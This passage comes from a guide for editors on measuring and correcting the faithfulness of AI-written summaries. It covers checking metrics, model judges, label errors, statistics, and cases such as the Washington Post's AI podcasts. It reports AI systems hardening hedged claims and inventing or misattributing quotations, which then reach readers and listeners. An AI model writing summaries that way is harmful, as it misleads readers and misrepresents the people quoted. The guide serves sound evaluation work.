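| Pell believes the cut was revenge | Arkwright believes the cut was revenge | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 | No |

The faithful wordings score lowest, and the one that names the wrong person scores highest. Word overlap can show roughly whether a summary covers the same topics as the reference, but it is no use for checking hedges or attribution.

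### Asking whether the article implies the sentence

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It can compare a summary directly with the article, so it needs no reference summary. SummaC, a metric from 2022, uses such a model to compare each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the article, then combines the results into one score.

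"May have delayed" doesn't imply "delayed", and "Pell believes" doesn't imply that Pell is right, so a good entailment model should reject both ferry sentences. But every sentence implies itself, so the model will accept any of Pell's untagged thoughts that the summary copies, such as "The council had never forgiven her for the bridge".

SummaC also favours copying in general. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from 2023 in which SummaC consistently scored extractive summaries above paraphrased ones. A paraphrased sentence often draws on several source sentences, none of which implies all of it. A low score may therefore mean only that the summary is paraphrased. The problem is probably worse for feature articles, where one sentence of a good summary may combine paragraphs that are thousands of words apart.

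The same team had more success when software only searched for evidence and people judged it. For each summary sentence, the software found up to three source sentences that might support it, and analysts decided whether they did. A tool that matched sentences by similarity of meaning found better evidence than an entailment model. This division of work suits a long feature article, where finding the right passage can take longer than judging it.

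### Checking one claim at a time

Software can also split a summary into small claims and check each against the source, much as the tester does when looking for additions. FActScore, which did this for biographies in 2023, made the approach popular. The score is the fraction of claims that the source supports.

One sentence of the flawed ferry summary would become claims such as "The council halved Pell's subsidy in 2019" and "The cut delayed repairs". The missing "may" is easier to notice when the second claim stands alone. A careful checker would reject "The cut was revenge" for the same reason.

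Splitting a summary into single claims can also create errors. If the software reduces "Pell believes the cut was revenge" to "The cut was revenge", the checker will reject the claim even though the summary correctly attributed it to Pell. Checking claims one at a time also can't show whether the summary lost the connection between them.

### Giving a model judge a list of questions

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's summary. The simplest kind answers a single question, such as whether the summary is faithful. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) replaced that question with 30 narrower ones written by a language model. The questions fall into five groups of six: factual accuracy, contradictions, support for claims, misrepresentation and certainty. The judge scores the summary from 1 to 10 on each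 question. A small program trained on English examples with human labels then turns the five group averages into a verdict.

The six questions on certainty ask whether the summary:

1. presents a tentative or conditional claim as definite;
2. adds confidence or precision that the source doesn't support, with words like "proves" or "exactly";
3. keeps the size of probabilities and frequencies, such as the difference between "likely" and "possible";
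4. leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests" and so overstates a conclusion;
5. credits claims to the same people, studies or evidence as the source, without turning them into a general consensus;
6. turns a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact.

The first and fourth questions directly cover the fault in "The cut delayed repairs", and the fifth covers the one in "The cut was revenge". The judge can still answer wrongly, but the questions direct it to the relevant faults.

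A tester who borrows the list should first reword it so that a high score always means the same thing. Questions 3 and 5 describe good behaviour and the other four describe faults, so a 10, taken literally, could be either praise or criticism. Only question 3 covers claims that became less certain, which was the more common change when the full GPT-5.4 rewrote research findings as news. Several questions in the other groups also cover speculation presented as fact, so one such error can lower the scores of several groups. None of the 30 questions covers tone or humour.

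Sheth and colleagues tested the list on summaries of BBC news in eight languages other than English. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the list scored 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for a single plain question and 72.0% for the best of the earlier checklists. The list's gains were largest in French and Spanish, but it did worse than the plain question in Burmese.

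A score of 4 for certainty doesn't show which claim is at fault. The judge's output is more useful if it quotes the claim and the matching passage from the article, so that a person can compare them.

### How often the checkers are right

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared entailment-type models and model judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. The best method, GPT-4o judging whole summaries, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked claims separately, so splitting a summary into claims doesn't automatically help, although the prompts also differed.

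One of the collections, FaithBench, contains summaries of 75 articles on which earlier checkers had often disagreed. No standard method scored above 68.8% on it. For each summary, Tamber and colleagues gave the judge model nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors people had marked. With this help, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0%. It rejected 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and wrongly rejected 27 of 203 faithful ones.

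A tester who has already marked a few summaries of an article by hand can give them to a model judge as examples before it reads the rest. In a test of this approach, o3-mini still accepted 74 unfaithful summaries, and the test left out summaries that people had found questionable or harmless. The articles also came from a set with a median length of only about 217 words.

GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models, and current ones are probably better judges. It's hard to measure how much better, because the human labels used to score them contain errors too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 collections used to test fact checkers and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 76.0 to 86.0 out of 100. MiniCheck, a small specialised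 checker, fell from second place to fifth among nine systems.

This clean-up may inflate the models' scores, because people reviewed only items on which at least one of four models had disagreed with the label. Any wrong label that all four models agreed with stayed in.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, also found that people often revised human labels in the models' favour. The researchers examined cases in two collections of news summaries where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original human label. Two adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of these cases in one collection and 87% in the other. However, the adjudicators were two of the researchers, and they had read the models' reasons before deciding. A fluent explanation can persuade as well as inform, so a tester should mark a claim before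 looking at the model judge's answer.

Hedges themselves may also affect a model judge's verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that adding words of doubt or confidence to answers changed model judges' verdicts, though more capable judges were affected less. Those judges were rating answers to questions and instructions, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with summaries of feature articles. The finding is still a reason to ask a judge about specific claims rather than for an overall verdict.

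### People give partial credit

Human readers can also be too lenient when they rate a whole summary at once. Most research counts a summary as faithful only if every sentence is faithful. Suppose s₁ to sₙ stand for its sentences, with 1 for a faithful sentence and 0 for an unfaithful one. The strict rule and a more forgiving one are then

strict score = the smallest of s₁, …, sₙ

average score = (s₁ + … + sₙ) ÷ n.

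A three-sentence summary with one false sentence scores 0 if a single false sentence fails the whole summary, and 0.67 if the sentence scores are averaged. Many collections have only one human label per summary, so it is unclear which rule people followed.

In August 2026, Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested this on four collections in *Averaging Bias*. Five open models judged each sentence, and the team calculated both scores for every summary. If people had applied the strict rule, their labels should have matched the strict score better, provided the models judged sentences accurately enough. The average score matched the labels better with all five models in two collections, and with three of the five in the other two. For Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five, the largest difference was a correlation of 0.47 for the average score against 0.39 for the strict score.

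Mistakes by the models could have produced the same pattern, because wrongly rejecting one sentence reduces the strict score to 0 but barely changes the average. The team labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand and found that every model made too few mistakes to explain the pattern. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

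The two collections with the clearest results are also the hardest to interpret. In HaluEval, ChatGPT generated the hallucinations, so the labels may partly reflect how the summaries were made. In the other, more than half the sentences in the hand-labelled sample were too fragmentary or unclear to use. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but the 61 confirmed errors show that people do pass summaries containing false sentences.

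A tester can avoid much of this problem by asking readers about one claim at a time. The bias also affects the choice of a model judge, because the judge that agrees best with lenient human labels may be the most lenient one rather than the most accurate.

### When a sentence is ambiguous

Some summary sentences are faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) propose a third verdict, "ambiguous", for these sentences. In one example, a summary reported Angela Merkel's view that Europe could no longer completely depend on others "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if Brexit is a separate reason for her view, but unfaithful if it means that Trump had commented on Brexit.

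Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and 131 (17%) counted as ambiguous after a review by two experts. Koupaee and colleagues sorted the causes into 16 types under three main categories, with about 7% left over. The ferry examples in the table are invented.

| Category | Share | Types include | Ferry example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 29% | Deduction, and inference from common sense or from values | "Islanders depended on the ferry for food" (the article mentions only their shopping) |
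| Meaning | 29% | Wording that is vague, broader or narrower than the source, or open to two readings | "The council replied at length" (this could mean thoroughly, or just in many words) |
| Context | 34% | Decontextualisation, which removes needed context, and conflation, which merges separate matters | "Official warnings and cuts preceded the stoppage" (the warning and the cut came from different people) |

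Some of these types overlap with errors that the tester should count. Decontextualisation includes presenting a hypothetical case as fact and removing an important qualification, both of which make a claim more certain than it was in the source. In one example of inference from values, a chief executive mocks a rival's phone at a conference. The summary says that people widely viewed this as unprofessional, but the source reports only that some of the audience gasped and others laughed uncomfortably. This is better treated as an unsupported addition, because nobody in the source expresses that view.

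"Ambiguous" should therefore be a last resort, for cases where two careful readers can each point to a plausible reading of the summary and one of those readings is faithful. "The cut delayed repairs" doesn't qualify, however hard the reader finds the decision. The tester should also report how many claims received this verdict, since frequent use can make any system look better.

People also disagree about what is ambiguous. Agreement between the first two annotators was about 0.40, where 1 is perfect, and rose to about 0.73 after the experts' review. Removing the ambiguous sentences brought the model judges' verdicts closer to the human labels, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes were different readings of ambiguous sentences.

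### What weak agreement allows

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

In the certainty study by Belem and colleagues, agreement among human raters had an alpha of about 0.25, meaning they disagreed roughly three-quarters as much as they would have by chance. The model judge correlated better with the consensus than a typical rater did (0.47 against 0.34).

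These figures support using the judge in place of one more rater when the goal is an average over many pairs of sentences, such as when comparing how often two systems harden claims. A score of 0.47 is too far from perfect to settle a dispute over a single claim. The judge did better than one typical rater, but that doesn't mean it would do better than a panel of five.

Belem and colleagues validated the judge only on pairs of texts that made the same claim, so a person or another tested tool still has to find the claim in the article that matches the one in the summary. The raters also compared short rewrites, so the result may not hold when a claim's hedge is several paragraphs away from it.

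The readers' consensus is a good standard for judging how certain a sentence sounds, because that depends largely on how readers take it and their average is close to what the tester wants to know. It is a poor standard for facts about the article, such as who called the cut "revenge", because the consensus will be wrong if most readers misremember them.

A model judge may score one quality of a summary well and another badly. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared expert ratings of news summaries from an older collection with scores from Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on four qualities. The table gives the alphas.

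| Quality | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (sentences connect logically) | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency (no conflict with the article) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Relevance (keeps the important content) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fluency (sentences are well formed) | −0.42 | −0.11 |

A negative alpha means that the judge and the experts disagreed more than they would by chance. Crowd workers' ratings of fluency also had a negative alpha (−0.39). The researchers suspect that their instructions contributed, because they had told the judges to look for formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. A small flaw in a question can therefore ruin one score while the others look normal.

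Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model judges' internal activity just before they gave a score. In most cases, the classifiers predicted the experts' ratings better than the judges' scores did. The internal activity apparently contained more information about a summary than the scores did, but people who use a chatbot can't see that activity.

### A worked example

Suppose each of the tester's four articles has five hedged claims. With five summaries of each article, there are 100 chances for a hedged claim to reappear. The tester finds 40 reappearances and marks 12 of them as hardened, so the hardening rate is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%.

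With only 40 claims, this rate is imprecise. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values, and works better with small samples than the simpler formula found in many textbooks. For a rate p, a sample of n and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.3 and n = 40, the interval runs from 18% to 45%. If another system hardened 8 of its 40 claims, its interval would be roughly 10% to 35%. The intervals overlap so much that you couldn't tell from this test which system was better.

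Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 40 claims as independent. Suppose they are 10 claims that each appear in four summaries. A claim that one summary hardens is likely to be hardened in the others, so the repeats add less information. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, or 2.5. The 40 claims then count as 16, and the interval widens to between 13% and 54%. Adding another article therefore usually improves the estimate more than adding five more summaries of the same one.

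This calculation excludes the 60 absent claims. Including them would lower the rate from 30% to 12% and reward systems for leaving claims out. For example, a system whose summaries repeat only 10 of the 100 hedged claims and harden 6 of them would then have a rate of 6%, even though 60% of the hedged claims in its summaries had been hardened.

Omissions need a separate rate. Most of the 60 omissions are probably legitimate in a 200-word summary, so it is more useful to count only missing claims that any acceptable summary must include. If each of the 20 articles has one such claim and five summaries leave it out, the rate of misleading omissions is 25%.

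Now a second reader marks the same 40 claims without seeing the first reader's marks.

| | Second reader: hardened | Second reader: not hardened |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: hardened | 9 | 3 |
| First reader: not hardened | 5 | 23 |

The readers agree on 32 of the 40 claims, or 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since both mark most claims as not hardened. The first reader marks 12 as hardened (30%) and the second marks 14 (35%). If they had marked claims at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65, or 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

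κ = (0.80 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 0.55.

The readers' agreement was a little better than halfway between chance and perfect. At least one reader called 17 of the 40 claims hardened, but they agreed on only 9 of those. Depending on how they settle the other eight, the final rate could be anything from 9 in 40 (23%) to 17 in 40 (43%), so disagreement between readers matters here almost as much as the small sample.

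The two readers should discuss the eight disputed claims and record a final mark for each. They should report the kappa from before the discussion, because any later agreement is partly a result of it.

### Five scores or one?

Each check counts something different, so the scores need different denominators.

| Score | What the tester counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | Claims that hardened or weakened, counted separately | Hedged claims that reappear |
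| Attribution | Views with a missing, wrong or vague speaker | Views in the summary that need a speaker |
| Additions | Unsupported additions, with invented quotations listed separately | All claims in the summary |
| Structure | Links that the summary lost or changed | Links in the article's argument |
| Tone | Summaries that gave their reader the wrong idea of the writer's attitude | Summaries that someone read for tone |

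An average score can hide the difference that matters most to an editor choosing between two products, though the editor may reasonably want one number because nobody will study five. Suppose one system makes 30% of hedged claims sound more certain and mishandles 4% of attributions, while another has the opposite rates. Both average 17%, but the first is a poor choice for investigations and the second for profiles full of rival opinions. *CHI* (2026) similarly notes that a summary with three wrong names can get the same score as one with three wrong numbers, though the two need different corrections.

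An overall mark from a model judge also weights errors in ways users can't see. Vasava and Jiang (*Beyond Scores*, 2026) added one type of error at a time to news summaries and had two small judge models, Themis and Prometheus, rate them from 1 to 5. Themis typically gave 2 to a summary with a swapped name or a reversed meaning, 4 to one with a wrong verb tense, and 3 to summaries with other errors. Prometheus gave 1 for swapped names and reversed meanings, but 4 for most other errors. Neither judge's users chose those weights, and the test didn't include summaries that dropped a hedge or left out who said something.

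If one number is unavoidable, the best choice is probably the share of summaries with no serious error. If 6 of the 20 summaries have none, the figure is 30%. Good structure can't offset an invented quotation in this score, as it can in an average. Longer summaries have more room for errors and so tend to score worse, which makes the figure suitable only for comparing summaries of about the same length. The five separate scores should still appear beside it, because an editor who sees only "30%" can't tell whether the other 14 summaries need a few hedges restored or a complete rewrite.

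## Correcting a summary and deciding whether to use it

An editor who finds that only six of 20 summaries are sound can correct the other 14, try to improve the system, or go back to writing summaries by hand. The choice depends mainly on what the summaries are for, because a mistake that hardly matters in a private note can be serious in a summary published under a magazine's name.

### Which failures matter for which use

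| Use | Most damaging failures | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| A reader deciding whether to open an article | Wrong subject or wrong conclusion | Use the summary unchecked |
| A reader who won't open the article | Hardened claims, missing speakers, a lost reversal | Look up any claim before repeating it |
| A reporter's notes on someone else's investigation | All of these, and added facts | Quote and cite only the article |
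| A magazine's summary of its own article | Invented quotations, a source's accusation presented as the magazine's | An editor checks every summary before publication |

People sometimes use a summary for more than one purpose. Someone may ask for a summary to decide whether to read an investigation, never open it, and repeat a claim from the summary a week later. A publisher should therefore assume that many people who see a summary will read nothing else.

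### How many errors are too many?

The editor should set a separate limit for each kind of fault before seeing any results. One stray adjective in every ten summaries may be tolerable, but the limit for invented quotations attributed to real people should be close to zero.

A small test can show that a system exceeds such a limit, but not that it meets it. If n independent summaries contain no invented quotations, the true rate could still be as high as roughly

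3 ÷ n,

which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Twenty clean summaries are therefore compatible with a rate of about 15%, and it would take some 300 to bring the upper limit down to 1%. Several summaries of the same article aren't independent, so in practice the number is higher still. However well a system did in the test, someone should search the article for every quotation before a magazine publishes the summary.

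### The Washington Post's personal podcasts

In December 2025 the Washington Post added "Your Personal Podcast" to its mobile app. Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product, explained the process to NPR (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). One language model turned a Post story into a short audio script, a second model checked the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice read the result. The app chose stories based on each listener's reading history.

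*'Iterate through'*, a Semafor article (Tani, 2025), quotes the company's internal review of its tests. In three rounds, testers judged between 68% and 84% of the scripts unpublishable. According to the review, further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding new risks. The product team still recommended releasing the tool, with a label warning that it was unfinished and could make errors, and planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

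The company wanted the fullest possible list of problems, so it told testers to fail any script they were unsure about. The failure figures therefore aren't error rates. A script might have failed for an awkward phrase or an invented quotation, and Tani doesn't give the number of scripts or the reasons they failed. But even if half the failures were overcautious, at least a third of the scripts would still have been unpublishable.

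*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that four people at the Post described mistakes in the podcasts less than 48 hours after the release. Some were mispronunciations, but in other cases the podcasts invented or misattributed quotations, or presented a source's view as the paper's position. These errors reached listeners despite the second model. The product team also had a scoring algorithm that covered factual accuracy and attribution, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. The Post's head of standards, Karen Pensiero, called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wanted the company to withdraw the tool immediately.

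A spokesperson replied that digital products normally go through research, prototypes and a beta version, and that the company launches them only if they succeed with customers. The app made clear that the podcast was in beta. This defence is much weaker for invented quotations than for a clumsy voice or a slow menu, because the people misquoted never agreed to take part in a test. The app also advised listeners to check the podcast against its sources, which is hard while driving and takes away most of the convenience. The staff union told Chappell that the paper corrects errors in its stories, and asked why it would support a technology "held to a different, lower standard".

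Personalisation also makes checking harder, because an editor can approve one summary that all readers see, but not a different episode for each listener. A publisher could avoid this problem by having an editor approve one script per article and letting software choose only among the approved scripts.

The Post was still experimenting with personalised AI podcasts in May 2026, according to *Behind the AI in the Newsroom*, MIT Sloan Management Review's interview with the paper's chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla. The Post doesn't appear to have published a later failure rate, so it is unclear how much the scripts have improved.

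### A trial that ended in a no

The press team for *Science* and the other journals of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) decided against using AI summaries after a year-long trial. Abigail Eisenstadt, the writer who ran the trial, described the method in a Grammar Girl podcast interview, *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. From January 2024, the writers nominated two research papers a week that they had already summarised for reporters, about 64 in all. ChatGPT Plus summarised each paper with three prompts, and the writers rated the results.

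In Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, science journalists rated ChatGPT's summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. The summaries averaged 2.26 for whether they could blend in with the team's own summaries and 2.14 for whether they were compelling. The journalists gave 30 ratings of 1, and only one summary got a 5 on either question.

In the tests described in CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, ChatGPT did best on review articles, which already explain other people's research. With new studies, it could restate the findings but not place them among earlier work, and it used "groundbreaking" so often that the team added an instruction to stop. One summary was so far off that a writer asked whether a colleague had put in the wrong paper. Most of the summaries could be fixed, but Eisenstadt said they needed more editing than she would bother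 with. The team concluded that the tool did not meet their standards.

These ratings are out of date, because the models predate those that reason before answering. The prompts also contained no examples of the team's style. The writers were comparing the summaries with their own and judging a tool that might replace them, as Eisenstadt acknowledged.

Later trials went better. In the Columbia Journalism Review's 2025 test of council-meeting summaries, most of the tools beat human writers at 200 words, but not at 500. Grammar Girl's host, Mignon Fogarty, also raised an OpenAI study of more than 1,300 tasks, in which experts judged Claude's work as good as or better than the professionals' in 47.5% of cases. Eisenstadt was unconvinced because someone would still have to edit the rest. Probably few of the tasks resembled a press summary.

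### When correcting is quicker than writing

Eisenstadt's objection about editing time can be put as a formula. Suppose it takes W minutes to write a summary by hand, C minutes to check an AI draft and R minutes to repair one. If the editor abandons a share q of the drafts and writes those summaries from scratch, the average time per summary is

C + (1 − q)R + qW.

This is less than W only if

C < (1 − q)(W − R).

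Suppose writing a summary takes 40 minutes and repairing an AI draft takes 10. An editor who abandons one draft in ten and writes her own instead saves time as long as each check takes less than 27 minutes. If she abandons seven in ten, the limit falls to nine minutes, which is very little time to compare a summary with a 6,000-word feature. The formula slightly understates the time saved by using AI because it leaves out the time needed to check a human-written summary.

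An ordinary reader can read a 6,000-word article in perhaps 25 minutes, and fully checking a summary of it would take longer. It makes more sense to look up the one or two claims the reader plans to rely on.

### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have measured some of the ways to improve a summary, but none of them on magazine features.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that name the fault | Measured on research findings, medical documents and news | Many faults remain, and new ones can appear |
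| Quoting key sentences word for word | No direct measurement | A true quotation can mislead out of context |
| Links to the supporting passages | Partly measured, on answers about sets of documents | The link can be right and the speaker wrong |
| A second pass by a model, using the item list | Measured for finding errors, not for correcting them | The model can miss faults or spoil sound sentences |
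| Human editing | The AAAS trial gives writers' opinions of the effort | Slow, and no figure for how many faults editors catch |

Adding instructions to the prompt is the easiest remedy to try first. They should be specific, such as "Keep each claim as certain as it is in the article, and name the person who holds each opinion." In the experiments, asking models to keep the level of certainty or the writer's voice helped, while a general request to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralising more common. After changing the prompt, the tester should repeat all five checks on new summaries, because an instruction that restores hedges might, for example, leave less room for the links in the argument.

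A word-for-word quotation is easy to check with a text search. Quoting suits sentences whose exact wording limits an accusation, such as "She appears to have told none of her passengers." But quotations take up space, and a summary made mostly of them would be an extractive summary, with the faults of that type.

Links make checking faster, though they don't correct errors themselves. They may also help readers directly. In a user study, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found that people couldn't tell well-supported text from fluent but invented text without help. A plain "Made with AI" label made them discount accurate text as well as false text. A display showing how much evidence supported the text let them tell the two apart when the display was accurate. In a technical check, even a misconception could have plenty of apparent evidence.

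For a second pass, the tester should give the model the article, the summary and the item list, and ask for a list of faults with the matching passages. A person can then accept or reject each proposed correction. The Post's second model shows the risk of skipping this review. Asking for a new summary is riskier than asking for a list of faults, since Belem and colleagues found that repeated rewriting can make claims sound more certain.

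### Correcting the ferry summary

It is easiest to delete first, because deletions make room for the words that need to go back in. In the flawed ferry summary, the editor can cut the "second marriage" quotation, the council's regards and the beloved lifeline. She then restores the speakers, the hedges and finally the links in the argument:

> The Harrow Point ferry has stopped because its engine failed. The council halved operator Dorothy Pell's subsidy in 2019, which may have delayed repairs. Pell believes the cut was revenge for her campaign against the bridge. Tom Arkwright, who looked after the engine, says she stopped caring about the boat when her husband died. The writer first blamed the council, but the engine log shows that two years before the cut, an inspector had told Pell to replace the engine within twelve months. Pell appears to have told none of her passengers.

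This version has 92 words, only ten more than the flawed one. It leaves out the joke about the council's reply, which is fair at this length.

Correcting a sentence can create a new fault. If the editor had written "Pell believes the council halved her subsidy as revenge", readers might wonder whether the cut itself was only her belief. The corrected summary therefore needs checking too, preferably by someone who didn't make the corrections.

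### Why the checker needs the article open

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) gives editors a reason not to check a summary from memory, even if they read the feature only yesterday. The study's 331 participants watched a short animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary that either matched the video or named the wrong sign. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video (SmarterArticles, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory*, 2026).

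People who read an accurate summary were more likely to remember the sign correctly (83.6%) than those who read a misleading one (44.8%). Nearly everyone (96.6%) still knew whether the scene took place by day or night, so they hadn't simply forgotten the video. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that the effect was the same whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written the summary. Trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either.

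The 39-point gap probably overstates the harm. Readers of the accurate summary had just seen the right answer, so part of the gap may come from that reminder. The score of 44.8% is also close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some participants may have formed a false memory, and others may only have become unsure.

The researchers also inserted the wrong sign themselves by editing AI-written summaries, so the experiment can't show how often AI summaries mislead witnesses. In a separate test, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit anyone. However, describing a video is a different task from summarising a text.

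An editor should compare the summary with the article itself and with a list of items she made before the summary could influence her. Her situation differs from that of these participants, who saw a 25-second animation rather than a feature article and knew the junction far less well than she knows her own pages, but the precaution takes little effort.

### What readers assume and whom they blame

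Many readers won't check a summary at all. In May 2025, BBC and Ipsos' *Trusted News* surveyed 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75. The EBU reported that just over a third of them, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Forty-two percent said they would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors.

People partly blame publishers for an AI assistant's errors, even when the publishers had nothing to do with them. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* reports that 36% of the adults surveyed thought AI providers should ensure the quality of the answers, but that people don't blame only the assistant. The questions were hypothetical, so a reader who met a real error might react less strongly or never notice it.

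AI summaries can also influence readers more than those readers report. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often swayed people who had marked it unhelpful. A warning that AI makes mistakes may do little for readers who are already sceptical but influenced anyway.

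AI summaries can help people learn, too. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generating the Past* that people who read AI-written summaries of historical events did better on factual tests than people who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles. Clear writing probably helps readers remember, but it may also help them remember a summary's errors.

### When a faulty summary gets out

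Before publishing summaries, the editor should decide who will correct them and which faults will stop publication. The BBC pointed out in 2025 that AI assistants often carry a disclaimer but have no way to correct errors, whereas news organisations acknowledge and correct theirs. A magazine can treat AI summaries like any other text it publishes, with a named editor, visible corrections and a record of what changed.

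If one summary states a tentative claim too firmly, it needs a correction and perhaps a note for the next test. An invented quotation is a reason to stop publishing summaries that no editor has checked, and to review the earlier ones. The editor should also tell the person misquoted, who may otherwise hear about it from someone who believed the summary. If the summary went out by email or as audio, the correction has to go out the same way, because changing the web page won't reach the people who received it.
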